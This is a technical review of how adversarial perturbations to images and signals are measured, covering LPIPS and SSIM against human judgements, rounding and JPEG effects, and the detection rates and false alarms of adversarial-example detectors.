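Suppose a position has two channels, with values of 3 and 4 in the original image and 4 and 3 in the altered one. Scaling each pair to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). If both weights are 1, the position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the attack had instead doubled the original values to 6 and 8, the contribution would be zero. When all weights are 1, each contribution is twice the difference between 1 and the cosine similarity, so, like cosine similarity, it is unaffected by pure rescaling.

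The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed online workers a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. In the version of LPIPS described here, they left the classifier unchanged and adjusted only the channel weights to predict the workers' choices. AlexNet has 1,152 of these weights, and about half became zero, including 80% of those in the first layer.

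The workers chose which of two changes looked larger, not whether either was visible, so an LPIPS of 0.1 does not by itself indicate whether a change can be seen. Scores from the AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS are also not interchangeable, because the versions have different layers and weights.

### Agreement with people

Zhang and colleagues tested how often each measure picked the same copy as a person did. Guessing would match the person's choice 50% of the time. People do not always agree with one another, so the last row gives the expected agreement between one person and the others.

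| Measure | Simple distortions such as noise and blur | Output of real image-processing software | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 59.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 73.9% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| A person | 80.8% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

SSIM did no better than L2 distance, which ranks patches of equal size exactly as RMS distortion does. This is partly because the simple distortions included shifts and warps, which SSIM was not designed for. LPIPS was clearly better, although the first column favours it because its weights were trained on the same types of distortion. AlexNet without any training on human judgements scored 70.6% in that column.

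A second experiment comes closer to testing whether people notice a change. Workers saw an original patch and a distorted one for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether the two were the same. Each worker also judged 40 control pairs, 32 identical and eight with obvious noise. Workers called 70.4% of the control pairs the same. Even if they spotted the noise every time, they called only 88% of the identical pairs the same, so the false-alarm rate was at least 12%.

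Zhang and colleagues used these answers only to check rankings, on the basis that a good measure should assign smaller distances to the pairs that people confuse. They could also have used them to estimate how LPIPS relates to the chance of noticing a difference. *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2022) describes the purpose of the data in the same way. Even at ranking, LPIPS does not always score highest. In one subcategory of the pairs, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) reports a ranking score of 55.9% for a method that needs no training data, against 46.9% for LPIPS.

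### Familiar changes as reference points

A score is easier to interpret alongside scores for changes that readers already know, such as a light JPEG re-encoding or a two-pixel crop followed by resizing. But an attack that scores no higher than the crop can still be easier to see. LPIPS compares the two images position by position, so cropping and resizing raises the score by moving almost every edge slightly. Few people would notice that shift, but more might notice faint grain in a clear sky with the same score. JPEG re-encoding is a better comparison for such an attack because it leaves edges in place.

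Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025) give some reference points in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, which seeks a way to recognise altered copies of known images. They measured how much various attacks and ordinary edits change 1,000 photographs. Besides measuring LPIPS, they totalled the increases and decreases in pixel values separately and reported the larger total as a percentage of the maximum possible.

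| Change | Larger one-sided total | Mean LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast reduced to 75% | 0.57% | 0.024 |
| Fast gradient sign method, strength 0.05 | 0.56% | 0.245 |
| PGD, strength 0.2 | 0.55% | 0.287 |
| Brightness reduced to 75% | 2.31% | 0.024 |
| Brightness reduced to 50% | 4.57% | 0.114 |
| Brightness doubled | 5.87% | 0.196 |

(The percentages look several times too small. Halving the brightness of an ordinary photograph lowers its values by roughly 20% of the range, not 4.57%. The comparison between rows still holds if the same error affects them all.)

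The first three rows have almost the same total change, but LPIPS is at least ten times as high for both attacks as for the contrast reduction. This fits the experiment with the macaw photograph, in which people tolerated about four times as much contrast reduction as PGD noise.

The brightness rows show that LPIPS can understate visible changes. A photograph at half its original brightness has an LPIPS of only 0.114, though most people would notice the difference at once if they saw the two side by side. Asghar and colleagues also remark that LPIPS can be small for brightness and contrast changes that visibly spoil a picture.

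Reference changes are most useful when researchers apply them to the same originals as the attack and score both with the same version of LPIPS. At least one reference should resemble the attack. For an attack that looks like grain, random noise of equal RMS is more informative than a crop or a brightness change. Researchers also need to test whether viewers can see the reference change. If viewers in a same-or-different test missed a given level of noise, an attack with a similar texture and a lower score probably has a good chance of going unnoticed too. Without such a test, "less than a JPEG" means only that the attack scored lower than JPEG compression at the quality setting the researchers chose.

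### Fixed cut-offs and the RAID scores

Asghar and colleagues also use fixed thresholds. They write that an altered image is generally similar to the original if its LPIPS is below 0.2, and that people can perceive the difference significantly above 0.3. They cite Zhang and colleagues for this, but that paper gives neither threshold. It evaluates LPIPS by whether the measure ranks changes as people do, and that ranking would stay the same if every score were doubled.

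The brightness results also conflict with the lower cut-off. Halving the brightness counts as "similar", and doubling it just barely does too. It may be fair to call two photographs of the same scene in different light "similar", but that does not mean nobody would notice the difference. The paper's hashing method works without the cut-offs, but they matter for the claim that an attacker would have to degrade the image significantly to escape detection.

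A more cautious use of the scores comes from Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, a set of 216,000 adversarial images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. They computed both scores at three limits on the largest pixel change. These are the means and standard deviations:

| Limit | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
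| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of these changes imperceptible. They state that a lower LPIPS supports a claim of less measured distortion, but not that the change is below a visibility threshold. They interpret 8/255 as giving the lowest measured distortion of the three limits, and the two larger limits as causing clearly measurable structural changes.

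In *Hide and Seek*, viewers with the original beside them flagged 62% of images from noise-based attacks with a limit of 8 steps. The attacks and photographs were different, but the result makes it risky to assume that a change with an LPIPS of 0.09 is invisible.

Cut-offs are also a problem because, as the standard deviations show, scores vary widely between images attacked at the same limit. The mean score at 16/255 is 0.24, but if the scores followed a bell curve, about 38% of the images would fall below 0.2 and count as "similar", while about 32% would be above 0.3 and count as significantly perceptible.

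The mean SSIM can hide a similar spread within one image. If an attack changes every value by 8 steps in a pattern unrelated to the picture, the SSIM is about 0.97 in grass with a standard deviation of 30 steps, but 0.48 in a perfectly flat area. A photograph that is three quarters grass and one quarter flat sky would average 0.85, the same as the RAID mean at that limit, but most viewers would look for the noise in the sky.

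### Concentrated and spread changes

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. A limit on it lets an attacker choose between making large changes to a few values and small changes to many. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much attacks rely on large changes to a few values. They kept the L1 limit and added a cap on the change to any single value, applied at every step of the attack's search. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' original success.

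Capped attacks might look gentler simply because they use less of the L1 limit. To rule this out, the researchers took each successful capped change, measured its L1 distance, and ran the uncapped attack on the same image with exactly that distance as its limit. They also calculated the effective support, which is the number of values that would have changed if the attack had spread its change evenly:

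$$S=\frac{\|r\|_1^2}{\|r\|_2^2}$$

For the APGD attack on ImageNet photographs, the cap reduced the median largest change from 117 steps to 4, although the L1 distances matched. It also raised the median effective support from 215 to 1,770 values.

The formula also shows that two changes with the same L1 distance can have different RMS distortions. For a fixed L1 distance, the L2 distance is proportional to 1/√S, so these medians imply an RMS distortion about 2.9 times lower for the spread change. If both versions used the full L1 limit of 20, the RMS distortion would be about 0.3 of a step for the spread change and 0.9 for the other, so the spread change already scores better on plain RMS distortion.

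Shirian and colleagues measured LPIPS in a separate comparison, where the capped and uncapped attacks had the same L1 limit but did not necessarily use the same amount of it. These are the results for ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier:

| Attack and cap | Success, uncapped / capped | Median LPIPS, uncapped / capped |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, 4/255 | 89.4% / 85.5% | 0.0155 / 0.0049 |
| SLIDE, 8/255 | 86.6% / 83.7% | 0.0098 / 0.0073 |
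| FMN, 8/255 | 90.1% / 88.6% | 0.0041 / 0.0025 |

LPIPS also fell when Shirian and colleagues included only images on which both versions succeeded, so differences in which images counted as successes do not explain the drop. A smaller total change might explain part of it. They add that their measurements do not directly show that people would notice the capped changes less often, though they consider the results consistent with lower visibility.

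That caveat matters for the uncapped scores. In the uncapped APGD images, the largest change was typically around 120 steps, which could appear as a bright or oddly coloured speck. Yet the uncapped LPIPS score of 0.0155 is lower than the 0.024 that Asghar and colleagues found for a mild reduction in contrast. LPIPS averages over all positions in each layer, so a few specks in a large photograph add little to the score.

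### Weaknesses inherited from networks

LPIPS depends on the kind of network that adversarial examples fool. If an attack can disturb a classifier's features without changing what a person sees, those features may be a poor guide to what a person would notice. Zhang and colleagues found that a network with random weights matched people's judgements only 64.3% of the time, barely more than L2 distance, so most of LPIPS's advantage over L2 comes from the features the network learned in training.

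LPIPS could overstate or understate how visible an adversarial change is. Liao and colleagues found that such changes can grow more than random noise does as they pass through a network, so an attack could receive a higher LPIPS than random noise that looks just as strong to a viewer.

LPIPS might also understate a visible change. Halving the brightness barely raises the score, perhaps because classifiers learn to recognise objects in bright and dim light. Training on human judgements can correct such insensitivity only for the kinds of change that people judged. These include noise, blur, warping, compression and the output of image-processing networks, but no adversarial attacks. Zhang and colleagues also found that training can fit the weights too closely to particular distortions. When they retrained all of AlexNet on the human judgements instead of only the channel weights, agreement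 with those judgements rose on the distortions used in training but fell from 65.3% to 64.3% on the output of real software.

All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would search for image changes that raise or lower LPIPS as much as possible and then ask viewers to judge them. An attacker can run the same search, because a program can calculate how each pixel affects LPIPS, as it can for a classifier's output. If an attack used LPIPS to choose a change, a low score is weak evidence that the change is invisible. Shirian and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their caps from success rates alone and computing LPIPS afterwards.

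SSIM and RMS distortion do not use a trained network, so reporting them alongside LPIPS gives some protection. Halving the brightness of a grassy window with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 30 steps gives an SSIM of about 0.65 and an RMS distortion of 66 steps. Halving the brightness is close to RAID's mildest setting by LPIPS. For this window, it is close to the middle setting by SSIM, and its RMS distortion is more than twice what the strongest setting allows.

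## Whether a sensor or automatic check would notice

"A sensor would not notice" can mean that a change is lost when the device stores its readings, that it is weaker than the sensor's noise, or that a program checking for tampering does not detect it. A change can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a change to the lowest-order bit of every pixel is weaker than the noise of many cameras in dim light, but it survives saving, and a program can detect it by comparing the image with the original.

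### What an 8-bit file keeps

Saving a value in an 8-bit file changes it by up to half a step, or 0.00196. If the errors are evenly spread, their RMS is the step size divided by √12, or about 0.0011 (0.29 of a step). This estimate applies to values that can fall anywhere between two steps, such as light readings or the output of a resizing program.

The values in an original loaded from a file are already whole steps, so saving rounds away any change of less than half a step. If an attacker changes every value by 0.6 of a step, saving rounds each change to a full step, and the distortion becomes two thirds larger than the figure computed before saving.

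Most attacks change different values by different amounts. Suppose the changes follow a bell curve around zero and nothing clips:

| RMS before saving, in steps | Values that differ after saving | RMS after saving, in steps | Remaining effect on a linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | almost 0 | almost none |
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 0.21 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.57 | 99% |
| 1 | 62% | 1.04 | 100% |

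The last column is for a model that adds up weighted pixel values, attacked with changes proportional to the weights. In the second row, saving the image hardly changes the RMS, but it shifts a few values by a full step and returns the rest to their original values. An attack that stopped as soon as the label flipped would probably fail after saving, because only 43% of its effect would remain. DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet was about the size in this row. A distortion figure computed before saving can therefore measure a change that isn't in the saved file.

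The rounding rule also matters. *DMS* (2024) lists rounding up, cutting off the fraction and rounding to the nearest whole number as common choices. If a program cuts off the fraction, an upward change of 0.1 of a step vanishes, but a downward change of the same size becomes a full step. If such changes were randomly up or down, the result would have an RMS of 0.71 of a step, seven times the original, and the picture would darken by half a step on average. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) describe cutting off as the typical choice in papers that convert to whole steps at the end of an attack. They also warn that recent attacks make such small changes that rounding alters them considerably.

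How much rounding weakens an attack depends on the attack. Carlini and Wagner ignored the whole-step requirement while searching, rounded at the end, and found that rounding slightly degraded their adversarial examples. They noted that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at a strength of 0.1, which is unsurprising for a change of 25 steps.

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) found larger losses in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*. They tested 20 open-source attack tools before and after converting the images to whole-number pixel values, and 14 became less successful. The gap in success rates exceeded 50% for eight tools, and in one case success fell from 100% to 10%. Changing the settings solved the problem for only one of the 14, the fast gradient sign method. An attack that searches among whole values from the start avoids the loss, and Bu and colleagues built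 one with a success rate close to 100%.

JPEG compression also rounds, and it can erase one change but keep another with the same RMS distortion. The encoder splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 frequency components, and rounds each component to a multiple of its own step size. Suppose a change has an RMS of 1 pixel step in a block, the components have a step size of 10, and the original was already compressed with the same settings. If the change is spread evenly over all 64 components, it moves each by 1, and they all round back. If it lies entirely in one component, it moves that component by 8, which rounds to 10.

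*Feature Distillation* (2018) uses this rounding as a defence and warns that it can add a larger error than the attack did. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) measures how much of a perturbation falls in each component and chooses the step sizes accordingly. It notes that removing the perturbation does not fully restore the original values, because the rounding changes them too.

### Changes weaker than the noise

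The light reaching a camera does not lie on whole brightness steps. If the values are spread evenly between steps, brightening the scene by 0.1 of a step moves about 10% of pixels up to the next step. The change can't be detected from any single pixel, but the average over many pixels rises by 0.1 of a step.

Noise hides weak changes less well than a comparison of RMS values suggests, because RMS reflects total energy and a program can examine each frequency separately. Suppose the noise has an RMS of 1, spread evenly over 1,000 frequency bands, and the change is a pure tone with an RMS of 0.1. Over the whole signal, the tone is 20 dB weaker than the noise. In the tone's own band, its power is 0.01 and the noise's is 0.001, so the tone is 10 dB stronger.

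A program that knows what pattern to look for can also use correlation. It subtracts the expected signal from the readings, multiplies what remains (y) by the pattern (r) value by value, and adds up the products:

$$z=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,y_i}{\sigma\,\|r\|_2}\qquad\text{average }z\text{ with the change}=\sqrt{n}\,\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(r)}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the RMS of the noise. Without the change, z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with a noise RMS of 2 steps, a change with an RMS of 0.1 steps raises the mean of z to 19, although the change is only a twentieth as strong as the noise.

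This result assumes that the program has both the pattern and the unaltered picture. Without the original, the picture's own content masks the pattern. If that content behaved like random noise with a standard deviation of 60 steps, the average z would be 0.65, far too small to detect. A program can use averaging without having the pattern, but only if the pattern repeats. Averaging a hundred readings of the same scene reduces independent noise to a tenth and leaves a repeated change at full strength. Averaging does not help if the change is tailored to each image.

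Rounding error is also less random than sensor noise. In a noiseless flat patch where every true value is 100.3 steps, every stored value has the same error of −0.3. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) points out that coarse rounding errors depend on local brightness, so they resemble adversarial perturbations more than random noise does. A rounding RMS of 0.29 of a step is therefore a poor guide to what stays hidden in smooth areas.

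### Checks for agreement

Some programs look for readings that contradict one another. Suppose a building has a main electricity meter and one meter for each of its two floors. The main meter reads 50 kilowatts and the floors read 30 and 20. The program computes

$$e=y_{\text{main}}-(y_1+y_2)$$

and raises an alarm if e is more than 0.3 in either direction, a tolerance set from the meters' normal errors. Altering one floor's reading by 1 kilowatt is a relative distortion of 1.6% over the three readings, but it puts e at more than three times the tolerance. On a cold morning, demand on both floors may double. All three readings then change by 100%, and e stays near zero because they still add up.

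A physical model can replace the second sensor. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 1 metre in a tenth of a second, so a recorded jump of 4 metres in that time contradicts its speed. Moving the map's origin would change the relative distortion, but the jump would still contradict the car's speed.

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) apply the same idea to a classifier's predictions. Their program classifies an image and a simplified copy with fewer colour levels or some smoothing, then flags the image if the two predictions differ by more than a threshold. A combination of such checks caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarms on around 5% of clean images. The eleven attacks tested were made without knowledge of the check, and Xu and colleagues do not guarantee that it would stop an attacker who knew about it.

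How well such checks work depends on the picture as well as the change. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) also uses coarse rounding for detection, with more levels for images with more varied pixel values. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.80% for the most varied images and 95.68% for the others.

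### Are larger changes easier to detect?

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) built *DEEPSEC*, a platform that re-implemented many attacks and defences so that researchers could compare them under the same conditions. They found that adversarial examples with larger perturbations are not necessarily easier to detect.

That finding is now best treated as mainly of historical interest. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019), published the same year, reported serious errors in the platform's attacks and test design. DEEPSEC gave the fast gradient sign method a success rate of 30.4% on MNIST at a strength of 0.3, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. Running DEEPSEC's version 16 times gave an average of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8%. The platform also built its attacks against undefended models and reused them on defended ones, and some of its distortion limits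 were as high as 0.6, although 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey.

Carlini does not directly discuss the claim about size and detection. Because the claim is only "not necessarily", one counterexample is enough to support it, so it could hold despite many errors. But a faulty attack could also produce a counterexample only because of its faults.

Newer tests support the claim on firmer ground. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, compared their own detectors with ContraNet, an older one that tries to reconstruct each image and flags those that it reconstructs badly. These are results for CIFAR-10, for one of the two new detectors:

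| L2 limit (largest RMS, in steps) | New detector: attacks / clean images flagged | ContraNet: attacks / clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (0.23) | 100% / 15.3% | 87.0% / 9.0% |
| 0.1 (0.46) | 100% / 29.5% | 87.8% / 9.0% |
| 0.3 (1.4) | 100% / 74.8% | 74.6% / 9.0% |
| 0.5 (2.3) | 100% / 92.7% | 85.0% / 9.0% |

ContraNet's false-alarm rate is constant, so its detection rates can be compared with each other. They do not rise with distortion, and the lowest is at a limit of 0.3.

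The new detector behaves differently because its threshold depends on the limit. It uses the classifier's margin q, the gap between its highest score and the next. If a change of given length can alter the scores by at most L times that length, then any successful attack x̂ on a clean image x within the limit ε satisfies

$$q(\hat x)+q(x)\le c\,L\,\varepsilon$$

where c is a fixed constant. Neither margin can be negative, so a successful attack must have a small one, and the detector flags images with small margins. A higher limit forces it to flag larger margins too, and more clean images then fall below the threshold. At a limit of 0.5, catching every attack means little, because the detector also flags nearly every clean image.

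For most networks nobody knows a useful value of L, so the detector estimates it for each image. As a result, the formal guarantee covered only 63% to 83% of the attacks in the table. Training the classifier on adversarial examples enlarges its margins. For the second new detector, this cut false alarms at a limit of 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%.

The rounding problem also affects the detectors' best results on large photographs. With a vision transformer and an L2 limit of 0.1, the second detector caught all attacks, with false alarms on only 3.6% of clean images. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that limit allows an RMS of at most 0.066 of a step. If the file stores whole steps, at most 650 of its 150,528 values can differ, by one step each. Saving the file would erase a change of that size spread evenly over the image before any detector received it.

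For other detectors, the size of the change hardly matters. In *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), a detector set to reject 1% of clean images had a detection accuracy above 98% for the fast gradient sign method at every strength tested.

Which attack is easier to detect also depends on the detector. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), a detector labelled FS caught 93.2% of examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 69.9% of those from PGD, while one labelled MN caught 39.3% and 87.9% respectively. If detection rates simply rose with distortion, both detectors would have the higher rate on the same attack.

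Larger limits can even help an attacker who knows about the detector. Yun and colleagues tested six detectors against such an attacker, with false alarms on 5% of clean images. They counted the defence as successful if the classifier was right or the detector raised an alarm. When the L-infinity limit rose from 0.01 to 8/255, the success rate fell from 75.4% to 33.7% with their own detector and from 88.4% to 13.8% with BEYOND, an earlier one. No detector did better at the higher limit. Some of the drop may come from more classifier errors rather than more missed alarms.

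### Errors at a radio receiver

In radio, the transmitter itself may alter the signal so that an eavesdropper's classifier misidentifies the signal type while the intended receiver still decodes the message. The relevant measure is then the number of errors the change causes at that receiver, much as changes to feature maps are judged by a tolerated loss in performance instead of by a human observer.

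The basic measure is the bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that the receiver gets wrong. Suppose a transmitter uses four signal points, each carrying two bits, and the signal is 10 dB stronger than the natural noise. A perturbation 20 dB weaker than the signal can have very different effects:

| Perturbation | Bit errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Behaves like extra noise | 1.3 |
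| Moves every point towards the boundaries between bit values | 2.2 |
| Moves every point away from those boundaries | 0.25 |

The perturbation-to-signal ratio is −20 dB in the last three rows, but the error rate varies almost ninefold. The error rate also depends on reception. If the signal were 20 dB stronger than the noise, errors would be extremely rare in all four rows.

Most digital radio systems add redundant bits that let the receiver correct a limited number of errors. While errors stay within that limit, the user loses no data and sees no sign of the perturbation, but beyond it whole packets fail. A test should therefore measure both bit errors and lost packets, with and without the perturbation, at several levels of natural noise.

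### Plotting detection against distortion

Researchers can measure whether an automatic check detects a change by plotting the share of altered samples it flags against their distortion, at a stated false-alarm rate. The curve should start at that rate, because samples with zero distortion are clean.

The detector's threshold has to be set on clean samples. Yun and colleagues sort the detector's scores for n clean samples and, for a false-alarm rate of α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 samples and a rate of 5%, that is the 950th score. When they set the threshold on 5,000 clean images and checked it on another 5,000, the actual false-alarm rate was 5.58%. The rate can be much higher if the incoming images differ from those used to set the threshold. In five such tests, resetting the threshold on images of the new kind brought the rate back to between 4.50%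 and 5.36%.

With the threshold fixed, researchers can test each attack at several strengths. They should save the altered samples in the format that the system receives and compute the distortion from the saved versions. They should then plot detection rate against distortion separately for each attack, and for an attacker who knows about the detector. A curve for random noise of the same distortion would show whether the detector responds to attacks or to any change. Researchers should count failed attacks separately. Xu and colleagues note that catching them can still help an operator identify a malicious user.

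The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how rare attacks are. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches every attack and flags 3.6% of clean images raises about 36 false alarms for each real one, and the people reviewing the alarms may soon start ignoring them.
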